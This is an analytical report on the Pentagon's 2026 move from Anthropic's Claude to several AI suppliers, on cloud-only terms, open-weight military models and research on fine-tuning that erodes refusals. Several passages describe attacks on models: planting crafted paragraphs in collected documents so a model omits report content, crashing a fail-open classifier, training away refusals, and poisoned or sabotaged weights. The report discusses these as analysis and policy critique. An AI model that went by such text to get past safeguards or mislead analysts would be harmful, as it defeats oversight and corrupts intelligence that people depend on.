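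Anthropic had considered a cloud-only compromise and rejected it. According to a source who spoke to The Atlantic, someone suggested during its negotiations that the Pentagon could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of weapons. Under that arrangement, Claude might analyse intelligence before an operation, but it would not make the decision to kill. Anthropic reasoned that modern military networks have no clear line between cloud and edge. Mesh networks can connect drones to one another and to data centres, and commanders will want to keep those connections because a more powerful model makes the drones more capable.

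According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the source also argued that there is ethically "a distinction without much difference" between a model making battlefield decisions on a server in Virginia and one doing so in the war zone. The source added that the Pentagon is trying to move computing closer to the fighting through its main cloud programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. This account comes from one unnamed person who presented Anthropic's side. However, Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic considered the cloud limit unimportant because it expected any use of its models with weapons to run through the cloud.

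The boundary between cloud and edge is hard to draw. Under the Pentagon's cloud rules, a shipping container of servers beside a military data centre can be part of a cloud. OpenAI did not say in its post whether similar servers on a ship or at a forward base would count as cloud or edge. A server a few kilometres from the drones would have much less delay than one in Virginia, and its short-range link would be harder to jam.

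OpenAI's other protection is its promise that its technology will not "direct" autonomous weapons. Shoker thought "direct" needed clarification, and expected OpenAI to accept a role for its models in an autonomous weapons system if it could find a suitable exception. She pointed to a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open-weight models. By her account, AI converted speech into digital commands in that trial. This translation is part of the weapon, and a mistake in it could send drones to the wrong place, though OpenAI might reasonably say that a person directs the swarm and its model only translates. Cloud-only terms can't cover open-weight models in any case.

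OpenAI's conclusion is therefore too strong. Cloud-only hosting prevents a weapon from running OpenAI's model without a connection, but a connected weapon could still get its targets from the model. The main advantage of cloud-only hosting is that every request has to reach a data centre, where OpenAI might be able to detect and block it. The cloud offers little protection against connected weapons unless the safety stack works, which brings back the questions about access, context and disagreement.

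### What the arrangement costs the military

A unit that relies on a cloud model can lose access to it because of jamming, a damaged cable or a fault in the login system. An outage at a data centre can affect many commands at once, whereas a fault in a vehicle's own computer affects only that vehicle.

Data centres can also be attacked. NatSecPulse's *Defense Tech Signal Wednesday* (2026) described drone strikes on three Amazon Web Services facilities in early 2026 as the first confirmed combat hits on large American-run commercial data centres. Keeping copies of the model at several sites would reduce the danger, but each additional site needs expensive hardware and its own security.

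Filters can also block legitimate requests at critical moments. In the example of a million prompts a day, a classifier that blocks everything it flags would deny about 1,000 legitimate requests a day. Military users often write about killing, explosives and surveillance, so a filter that works well for the public might make many more mistakes on their prompts. OpenAI can tune the filter for them, but every exception makes it easier for a forbidden use to get through.

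The designers also have to decide what happens if the classifier crashes. The model can stop answering until someone repairs the classifier, which might leave an operations centre without help during an attack. Or it can keep answering unfiltered, which gives anyone who wants to avoid the safeguards a reason to crash the classifier. OpenAI has not disclosed which it chose.

Emil Michael, who had complained about depending on Anthropic, said that he needed a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle", according to The Republic. Yet OpenAI's published terms give it more power over a running system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI can change which requests succeed by installing a new classifier, without changing the model's weights. Michael wrongly believed that Anthropic had a stronger form of this control. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms on the day that Hegseth announced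 Anthropic's designation.

The Pentagon can limit this risk by testing each classifier update before use and keeping the previous version to reverse a bad change. Both precautions slow OpenAI's response to misuse. For work that can't stop, commanders would also want a second model that doesn't depend on the same company, filters or data centre.

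## Replacing Claude with several suppliers

Claude was the only large language model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks when Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. He gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems within 180 days, by about the end of August. The switch took until roughly the start of October and left the Pentagon with models from several companies.

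### What had to be rebuilt

Installing a different model is the easy part of replacing Claude. "It's simple to swap out the models," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Once the new model is running inside the network, an administrator can redirect an application's requests to it within minutes.

Most of the work of replacing a model is in changing the software around it, which engineers wrote to suit that model's output. Suppose an officer asks which units reported fuel shortages on Tuesday, and the application uses the model to turn the question into a database query. If the old model returned only the query and the new one adds a polite sentence first, the database will reject it. Engineers would notice that quickly, but they might take much longer to notice that the new model interprets "Tuesday" in local time where the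 old one used Greenwich time, because the query would still run and would list the wrong units. To catch such faults, they have to run a large set of old questions through the new model and compare its answers with the old model's.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes in the department can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. She also worried that users who had learned over months which of Claude's answers needed a second look might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

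The Pentagon was also fighting a war with Iran. Palantir had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which sorts intelligence and helps to rank targets. The Washington Post's sources said the military would keep using Claude in Maven until a replacement was ready, according to Paige McNamee's summary for the news site Capital Brief. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" after Hegseth's ban. Kahn said Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon, so people still had to act on its answers. If the newspapers' sources are right, the Pentagon was relying in combat on a product it had just declared a security risk, which suggests it had no replacement ready.

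### Has the migration finished?

The replacements arrived slowly. In March a senior Pentagon official said that xAI's model, Grok, had been "onboarded" for classified use but was not yet active, according to The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

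On September 10, after the deadline had passed, Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Michael didn't say what this was a percentage of. If he meant users, moving Maven alone could account for much of it, even with dozens of small custom tools still depending on Claude.

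The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report of October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of so many systems. The migration appears to be complete, though the evidence is a second-hand press report with no count of systems. The article also doesn't mention what happened to the weights, and an unused copy stays on the cloud company's machines until somebody deletes it.

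Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the comparison may not have been fair, because users were probably comparing a recent OpenAI model with a copy of Claude that had been on the network for some time.

### The terms for Gemini and Grok

Google signed its agreement on the afternoon of April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). More than 580 Google employees had just urged the company's chief executive to refuse all classified work. Google confirmed that it had amended its contract, but most of what is known about the terms comes from press reports.

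Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a sentence under which the system "should not be used for" large-scale spying on Americans or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than a ban. The last phrase may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence would permit mass surveillance of Americans so long as a person supervised it.

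Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Accounts differ on whether Google must make these changes. The Next Web writes that the government "can request adjustments", while Tom's Hardware reports that the contract requires Google to help make them. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, took the stronger view, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google "can't veto usage" and calling the terms "shameful".

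Filters sometimes need adjusting for ordinary reasons. One designed for the public might block an army engineer's question about clearing mines, and OpenAI would presumably relax its own filter in that case. But OpenAI claims the right to refuse requests to adjust its filters, and Google may have given up that right.

Google confirmed that the Pentagon gets access through an API. An API can run entirely inside a closed network, so secret prompts don't necessarily travel to Google's ordinary servers. Google already has an air-gapped cloud that could host such an API. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says DISA has authorised that cloud for secret data, and Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* reports that Gemini is cleared for secret and top-secret work on Google's isolated systems. None of these sources states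 that the April agreement uses that cloud.

If it does, Google is both the developer and the cloud company. Anthropic relied on Amazon to host Claude Gov, but Google's own cleared staff could run the machines. The Next Web says that Google cannot see what the Pentagon asks Gemini on an air-gapped network. Whether that is true depends on who operates the cloud and what the contract lets them read.

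Google also sells a smaller air-gapped appliance, which it advertises as a way to run Gemini "at the edge and in disconnected environments". OpenAI's cloud-only terms would rule out running its models on such a device. No similar limit appears in press accounts of Google's deal.

In February, Google withdrew from a weapons project, a $100 million contest to build voice controls for drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Another contractor might still be able to build something similar with API access to Gemini, and on Turner's reading Google could not veto it.

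Less is known about Grok. xAI, now part of SpaceX, accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The official announcements don't identify who hosts the model on classified networks or who runs its filters.

Some officials had doubts about Grok. A March statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat from Massachusetts, quotes press reports that a National Security Agency review had found "particular security concerns" that didn't apply to other models. The review is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the concerns involved leaked data, weak safeguards or something else. Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risk.

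| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes (published by OpenAI) | "Any lawful government purpose" (press) | All lawful use (press) |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Red lines, with conditions attached (published extracts) | "Should not be used for" them without human oversight (press) | No limits reported |
| Host | A cloud that OpenAI has not named | Not stated; Google has its own isolated cloud | Not stated |
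| Who controls the filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which adjusts them at the government's request (press) | Not stated |
| Contract papers released | Classified-network amendment, partly redacted | 2025 prototype deal and amendments only | 2025 prototype deal and amendments only |

All three run on networks kept apart from the public internet. The War Department announced in May that the companies would deploy at both IL6 and IL7.

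The Intercept's documents don't fill most of these gaps, and Congress has also had trouble getting the terms. In a July letter, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the eight companies' contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text and any differences between the suppliers.

### What several suppliers solve

Michael has argued that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He told reporters that a sole supplier might fall behind and leave the military with a second-rate model. This is a better argument for several suppliers than the fear of sabotage, because it applies even if the Pentagon and the company are on good terms.

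The eight companies don't give the Pentagon eight alternatives to Claude. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies in an interview quoted by DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Reflection, a start-up on the list, had not yet publicly released a model, according to Warren's letter. The Pentagon tested models from three companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, as replacements for Claude.

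A second model also helps during an outage, provided that it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose that each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is less than an hour a year. But if both run in the same data centre, and that data centre is down for 40 hours a year, users lose at least those 40 hours however many models they have. The spare also has to work with the application, and a model that nobody has tested with Maven is not much use to a Maven operator during an attack.

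Another benefit, Kahn told DefenseScoop, is that people who can put the same question to several models will learn that the models differ, which she thought would help them understand sooner what the systems can and can't do. It should also make users less likely to trust whatever the computer tells them. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because developers train them on much of the same public text and they can share a mistake.

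### What several suppliers add

Each new supplier needs copies of its weights at each classification level, probably with a spare at another site and another copy for testing. Three companies at two levels would then need 18 copies, compared with six for one company. Somebody has to guard every copy, and each company's weights are worth stealing.

Using several suppliers also means that staff at competing companies, instead of just one company, learn which tasks the military wants AI to do. The 2025 contracts, which the Pentagon released to The Intercept, let all four developers receive test data for the Pentagon's tasks and briefings on its missions and plans. The companies brief the Pentagon on their models and on likely future risks. These exchanges help a developer find faults before it delivers a model.

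Suppliers with stricter terms also come under pressure. If OpenAI's filter blocks a request and Gemini answers it, the officer has more reason to use Gemini next time than to complain to OpenAI. OpenAI would lose business without anyone threatening it, and the least restrictive supplier's terms would in effect apply to the whole network. The filter would still have some value, because switching models takes effort and might leave a record.

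Warren's letter cites a New York Times report that some officials hoped the May deals would pressure Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". In February, OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms as OpenAI. If the Pentagon had made those terms a minimum, a company could have kept them without losing work to a more permissive rival. In April, Google signed an agreement that appears to be looser than OpenAI's.

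Being the only supplier had given Anthropic a little protection. The Pentagon had to keep using Claude for about seven months after the blacklisting, but it still did not accept Anthropic's two restrictions. A company that is one of three suppliers has less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

### How quickly new models arrive

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That would keep the classified copies from falling far behind the public models.

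Actual installations have taken much longer. OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, a platform that handles only unclassified work (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*). It went live there 203 days later, on August 31, though some of that time may have gone to contracts and engineering rather than testing. On the classified side, if Michael's "months ago" means June or July, Maven got its new models four or five months after OpenAI signed.

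These were first installations. Updates should go faster because the cloud is already approved and the application works with that company's models, but the new weights still need testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said of the 2025 contracts that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon's pace allowed. She pointed out to DefenseScoop that the department had recently cut its operational testing office in half.

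Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and the Pentagon takes T months to test and install each one. If the Pentagon can test several versions at once, each model will be T months old when it arrives and T + 3 months old when the next one replaces it. Users would have a model between one and four months old if the delay is one month, and between seven and ten months old if it is seven. If the Pentagon can test only one version at a time, a seven-month delay means a new model arrives every seven months, and a model may be 14 months old before it is replaced.

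This is harder with three suppliers, which at that rate would produce 12 new versions a year. The Pentagon would have to test each one or keep using older versions of some models. It could also give each supplier's model a different job and update only the models whose jobs most need a current version.

The developers could save time by testing their models on the Pentagon's test data before delivery. That would catch obvious failures early, but a developer that has the questions may train its model to do well on them, deliberately or not, so the Pentagon would need to keep some of its tests secret from the developers.

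An old model also keeps faults that outsiders know about. Most people can't prompt a model on a classified network, but they can write documents that it will process. An enemy could test thousands of phrasings on the public version of the same model until they found a paragraph that made it, for example, leave out part of a report. They could then plant that paragraph in files that American intelligence was likely to collect. A fix to the public version would not reach the isolated copy, which would remain vulnerable unless the government version's special training happened to prevent the attack.

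Until new weights arrive, staff inside the network can filter out the known wording, change the application's instructions or warn the analysts, but somebody has to tell them about the fault first. The companies could do this in their briefings to the Pentagon, although Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

Faster updates would fix known faults sooner but leave less time to look for new ones. The government's lawyers argued in the Anthropic case that a supplier could hide sabotage in the next version of its model. If the Pentagon takes that risk seriously, 30 days is a short time to rule it out, and the same limit would apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

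## Militaries that hold open-weight models outright

OpenAI, Google and xAI keep the weights of their best models private, so the Pentagon needs a company's agreement to get one of these models and each new version of it. An army can copy the published weights of an open-weight model onto a classified network without telling the company that made the model.

### ChatBIT and Meta's licence

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta had published the year before. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published in Dawn. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer questions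 from people making operational decisions.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They reported that the resulting model, ChatBIT, beat some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The paper therefore shows only that PLA researchers had the weights and retrained them.

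For fine-tuning, 100,000 records is plenty. That many can teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a good answer, though they probably can't make a 13-billion-weight model reason like a much larger one. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of text fragments that go into most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer needs trillions of fragments to train a model from scratch, and Meta had already done that.

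Meta's licence prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. A spokesperson added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was spending more than a trillion dollars on AI. Meta had no way to take the weights back. Other Chinese papers described using Llama for police intelligence work and for training electronic warfare strategies. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar".

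A licence like Meta's mainly restrains people who expect to be sued over it, such as American defence contractors. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta lifted the restriction for them, which changed neither the weights nor the PLA's access to them. Fortune (2024) called the timing awkward, since Meta was letting US contractors do roughly what the PLA researchers had done without permission. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, argued that if America faltered, Chinese open-source AI would become the world's standard.

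### What American forces actually run

The best evidence of open-weight models on a classified network concerns CamoGPT, a chatbot that the US Army's AI Integration Center first deployed in the spring of 2024. *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* (Comanse, 2025), an article for an Army magazine, reported that CamoGPT could process classified data on the secret-level network SIPRNet. It put the total number of users at 75,000 but did not say how many used the chatbot on SIPRNet. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, told Comanse that his team didn't train models. He said, "We simply host published, open-source models" from companies like Meta, Google and Mistral.

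The Marine Corps' *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* (2024) confirms that CamoGPT was available at IL6 by October 21, 2024. The message suggested using it to write award citations, summarise reports and draft weekly situation reports, and warned that its answers could be "entirely incorrect". The message went out about two weeks before Meta began to allow military use of Llama. It doesn't name the models, so it doesn't show whether the Army was running Llama in breach of the licence, as the PLA's researchers had.

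CamoGPT is also a partial exception to Emil Michael's remark, reported by Vincent, that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Claude was the only leading closed model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the Army's CamoGPT ran open models. The Pentagon did not turn to those models when it lost Claude. Michael named ChatGPT and Grok, both closed, as Claude's replacements in Maven.

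By then the services were already moving towards commercial products. In January 2026 the Army told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT had gained users when there was no service-wide platform and had since returned to research and development (*Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*, 2026). The Air Force was phasing out NIPRGPT, an unclassified chatbot. Nordot reported in 2024 that it also ran on open models. The Army's newer platform offers more than 23 models. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* lists Mistral and several open models beside closed ones from OpenAI and Google, but the list doesn't show which models people use.

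### gpt-oss, Nemotron and Beam

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It used a standard software licence, Apache 2.0, that does not restrict military use. The smaller model has about 21 billion weights, most of which take up roughly half a byte each:

21 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 11 gigabytes

A good laptop can hold that, so a unit can run the model where it has no link to a data centre.

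The company EdgeRunner has adapted gpt-oss-20b for soldiers. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It then compares the result with GPT-5, at that time OpenAI's main closed model, on tests of combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 except on combat medicine at its high reasoning setting and general military knowledge at its low one. It lost little general ability, apart from some skill at school mathematics at the low setting.

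This is a good result for a model that fits on a laptop, but EdgeRunner both chose the training data and wrote the tests, which makes a strong score easier to get. Headquarters staff might also want the model to work through a long and contradictory set of reports, which takes more than knowing Army doctrine. The paper recommends small local models for air-gapped devices but does not report that any unit has adopted this one. The drone-swarm trial that Sarah Shoker described is closer to military use of OpenAI's open models, but it doesn't show them running on a classified network either.

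Two of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement were included largely for their open models. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron family, which TechSpot describes as built for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The other company, the start-up Reflection, released its first model only on October 5, five months after signing (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026). The May announcement set out plans, and it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the new tools (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

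Nvidia's promotional *Open Models, Closed Environments* announced that Palantir would bring Nemotron into air-gapped government systems, where agencies could retrain it on their own data and own the resulting weights. It names no agency that has done so on a classified network, and its examples of government work are food safety and highways. Nvidia has a financial interest in recommending this approach because it sells the chips customers use to run models themselves.

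### France's agreement with Mistral

France is building on models from one domestic company, Mistral, and running them itself. In March 2025 the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding between Mistral and AMIAD, the ministry's defence AI agency. A three-year framework agreement followed that December, covering the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that Mistral said its products would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models on defence data.

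Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* attributes France's choice of Mistral partly to American law, which can apply to data that American companies hold abroad. The US Army was evidently less worried about using foreign models, since its CamoGPT system was hosting Mistral's on the Army's own networks.

French forces seem to be using the technology. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic unit called Pendragon as uses. It is harder to establish whether any of this happens on a classified network. France has a classified AI supercomputer, ASGARD, but Army Recognition describes it as another part of the same national strategy and doesn't report that Mistral's models run there.

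France's agreement with Mistral is also not purely an open-weight arrangement. Mistral publishes some of its models and keeps others private, and accounts of the agreement don't specify which kind France gets. Mistral also still has a role after delivery, because it fine-tunes the model and provides services. If France ever fell out with Mistral, it could continue to run and retrain any model the company had already published.

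### The case for owning the weights

Anthropic and the Pentagon could quarrel because Anthropic had terms to insist on and could withhold its next version. A model under a licence like gpt-oss's leaves much less to dispute, because the government has no usage policy to negotiate and doesn't need to call anyone for an exception during a raid. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint finished days after the blacklisting, argues that a government holding the weights "commands the capability on its own terms". It doesn't depend on a supplier's policies, finances or supply of cleared staff.

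The holder can also retrain the model on anything. Brandon Stackpole, who manages a US Army programme for classified communications, thinks the advantage will go to countries that make specialised tools for their most critical missions rather than to whoever builds the largest general model. An agency could make such tools from an open model without showing its secrets to a company. It could also try to remove the model's refusals. The Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for "Mission Models" that would rarely refuse, but it needs nobody's consent to retrain gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it for harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become.

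*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists five ways a supplier can limit what a military does with a model. Applying the list to both kinds of model shows where the argument for open weights holds.

| Source of the supplier's influence | Closed model on a classified network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | Usage policy, trained refusals and sometimes filters | Licence terms, if any, and refusals that the holder can try to train away |
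| Updates | The Pentagon approves new weights; OpenAI says it updates its own classifiers | Nothing changes unless the holder changes it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can refuse to supply the next version | The developer can stop publishing new versions |
| Missing information | Much depends on what the developer discloses | Anyone can examine the weights, but many developers withhold the training data |
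| Habit | Staff adapt their work to what one model does well | The same |

Open weights help most with restrictions and updates, and less with withdrawal than Grogan suggests. Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon already had, so the Pentagon was nearly as secure against losing them as if it had downloaded open weights. Judge Katsas was worried about the next version, and nothing obliges Meta or OpenAI to publish another open model or to keep the same licence if they do. The government could keep improving an old model by fine-tuning it, but it would fall behind unless it also paid for the expensive part of training.

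Wei and Shu want the government to own the software around the model. That software would route each request, apply the rules, keep the logs and require a person's approval before anything consequential happens. The models could be open or closed and would be replaceable, and Wei and Shu don't conclude that militaries need open weights. Their paper is conceptual, and they have not tested the design. Still, their proposal is closer than Grogan's to what the Pentagon did in 2026, when it signed up several suppliers of closed models and kept open models as a smaller effort.

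An agency that retrained Nemotron under Nvidia's plan would own its model but would still depend on Palantir, whose platform would run the model and whose software would manage access to the data. If the agency and Palantir stopped working together, the agency would keep the weights but have to rebuild much of what made the model useful.

### How far behind open models are

Grogan wrote that open models have "reached frontier performance", but seven months later Forlini wrote that they still lag closed models "in many cases". She also described China as dominating the competition among open models and gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 as popular examples.

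American models are the relevant ones for the Pentagon, which described its May suppliers as part of the "American technology stack". Reflection has not caught up with the Chinese developers. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from July that its developer had already replaced in August.

A lag might not matter much if open models reached classified networks sooner. Let G be the number of months by which an open model trails the closed one, and let T(open) and T(closed) be the times the Pentagon needs to install each. The open model is then at least as current if:

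G + T(open) ≤ T(closed)

OpenAI's models seem to have taken four or five months to go from contract to use in Maven. If, for illustration, open models trail closed ones by six months, even an open model that the Pentagon installed on the day of its release would be a month or two behind the closed models in Maven. If installing a closed model took seven months, as it did on the unclassified GenAI.mil, the Pentagon would have one month to test and install an open model before it fell behind the closed one. Skipping the contract talks saves time, but testing takes just as long, and perhaps longer without a developer to answer questions.

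Plenty of military work doesn't need the best model. A somewhat weaker model's summary of a maintenance log is probably fine. On a laptop in the field with no connection, a small open model may be the only option, since OpenAI's cloud-only terms keep its closed models off such devices.

### Running a model without its maker

CamoGPT's team consisted of three service members and five contractors. They could host models, but when Comanse wrote about them, they were still hoping for one that knew Army acronyms and doctrine. They had not used the freedom to retrain models, which is central to the sovereignty argument, and CamoGPT gave users retrieval instead.

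There are good reasons not to fine-tune besides a small staff. Fine-tuning on secret files would make the new weights secret too, and the Army would have to repeat the work for each new base model or stay on the old one. An agency can pay a company to do this, and Nvidia sells support for Nemotron, but the agency would then have a supplier again, which could decline to renew the contract.

The developer of a closed model can warn its customers privately about a fault, but warnings about open models often come as public papers, which an enemy can read the same day. An enemy can also download the exact weights and use them to calculate which wording will mislead the model, instead of guessing from its answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may make some of these attacks fail, but the Army couldn't count on that.

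Doubts about origin are strongest for Chinese models, which are also the best and most popular open ones. Forlini found them in the first four places among open models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, with Nemotron next and gpt-oss much further down. TechSpot quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that security is "frankly enhanced" by openness. Openness does let outsiders run tests that they can't run on Claude, but the weights are billions of numbers with no record of how they were produced, and a poisoned model can pass many such tests. Even a model with an American name could be Chinese in origin, because a contractor could fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under a new name.

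### Who would notice misuse

If an agency used a downloaded model to search Americans' phone records, the developer would have no logs to check, no engineers on site and no partner like Palantir to ask. Under gpt-oss's licence, it might also have no grounds to complain.

People who think elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools may regard this as an improvement. Congress, inspectors general and the courts would keep their powers, and a software company was never a very legitimate substitute for them. But they need information, and companies have been an important source of it. Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov came out because Anthropic sued, and The Intercept got its documents by requesting contracts. When a military downloads a model for free, there may be no contract to request. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) already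 raised concerns about misuse and about how the Pentagon informs Congress and the public of its use of these tools, even though the companies it dealt with had signed agreements.

Outsiders know even less about other countries' armed forces. They learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper about it. A military with an important system would have little reason to publish one. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) criticises international forums on AI for paying little attention to military use of open models. A treaty on such use would face the same difficulty as Meta's licence, because inspectors can't count copies of a file that anyone can download.

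## Experiments on whether safeguards survive retraining

An agency that has a model's weights on its own machines can retrain the model or run it without its filters, and the developer won't see. It can also test the model without limit, whereas a company selling access online might suspend an account after a few hundred attempts at the same forbidden question. And it can run altered versions side by side while keeping an untouched copy to show inspectors.

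Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. But a military would more often retrain a model for ordinary reasons, such as teaching it doctrine and acronyms, and this can unintentionally damage the safeguards.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) retrained eight chat models, with between 8 billion and 32 billion weights, on ordinary public data: general instructions, coding requests, school maths problems and medical exam questions. Most of the training runs used only 1,600 examples. The researchers then sent 288 harmful requests to each of the 138 retrained models. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

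Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to list the steps after training on 1,600 general instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems. The original model complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. The versions with weakened refusals complied with 34% to 59% when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and with 54% to 84% when it adjusted all the model's weights.

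Retraining on general instructions or coding requests usually weakened refusals, while retraining on maths or medical questions mostly didn't. But maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after training on the same collection of maths problems, where Cao and colleagues found none. It describes a training method that preserves refusals much better, which an agency could use if it wanted to keep them.

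Harmful compliance also varied by chance, differing by as much as 26 points when Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but different random choices. An agency would therefore have to test every retrained copy rather than approve a training recipe once and reuse it.

The researchers also examined what had changed inside the models. They built a simple detector that uses a model's internal numbers to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the 138 retrained versions. At the end of the user's request, the detector worked as well as before in all of them, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But a few fragments of text later, just before the model begins its answer, it typically missed 39% of the harmful requests in models with weakened refusals, compared with at most 3% at the earlier point.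 The retrained models still registered that a request was harmful, but this had less effect on what they did next. This should make it easier for an agency to repair the damage, because the model doesn't have to learn the distinction again. A detector placed at the earlier point might also keep working as an alarm after the refusals have weakened.

The closest evidence on military retraining is more reassuring. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b on 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might treat as unsafe. The original gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% and the retrained version refused 96.7%, even though EdgeRunner had retrained it on a thousand times as many examples as most of the runs on ordinary public data used.

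There are a few possible reasons. EdgeRunner's records were questions and answers about doctrine, which are more like medical exam questions than general instructions. FitzGerald and colleagues also got their best results by changing the weights in steps at most a twentieth the size of those Cao and colleagues used when they retrained whole models. Or gpt-oss may withstand retraining better than the other models. Results from one model aren't enough to tell.

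EdgeRunner didn't regard this as a success, since it sells models to the military and wants them never to refuse a soldier's legitimate question. Refusal rates on the veterans' questions ranged from 26% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to 98% for one of Amazon's models, with Claude 4.5 Opus at 45%. Such frequent refusals give soldiers a good reason to ask for a different model, so an agency may well decide to weaken the refusals on purpose.

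### Narrow training with broad effects

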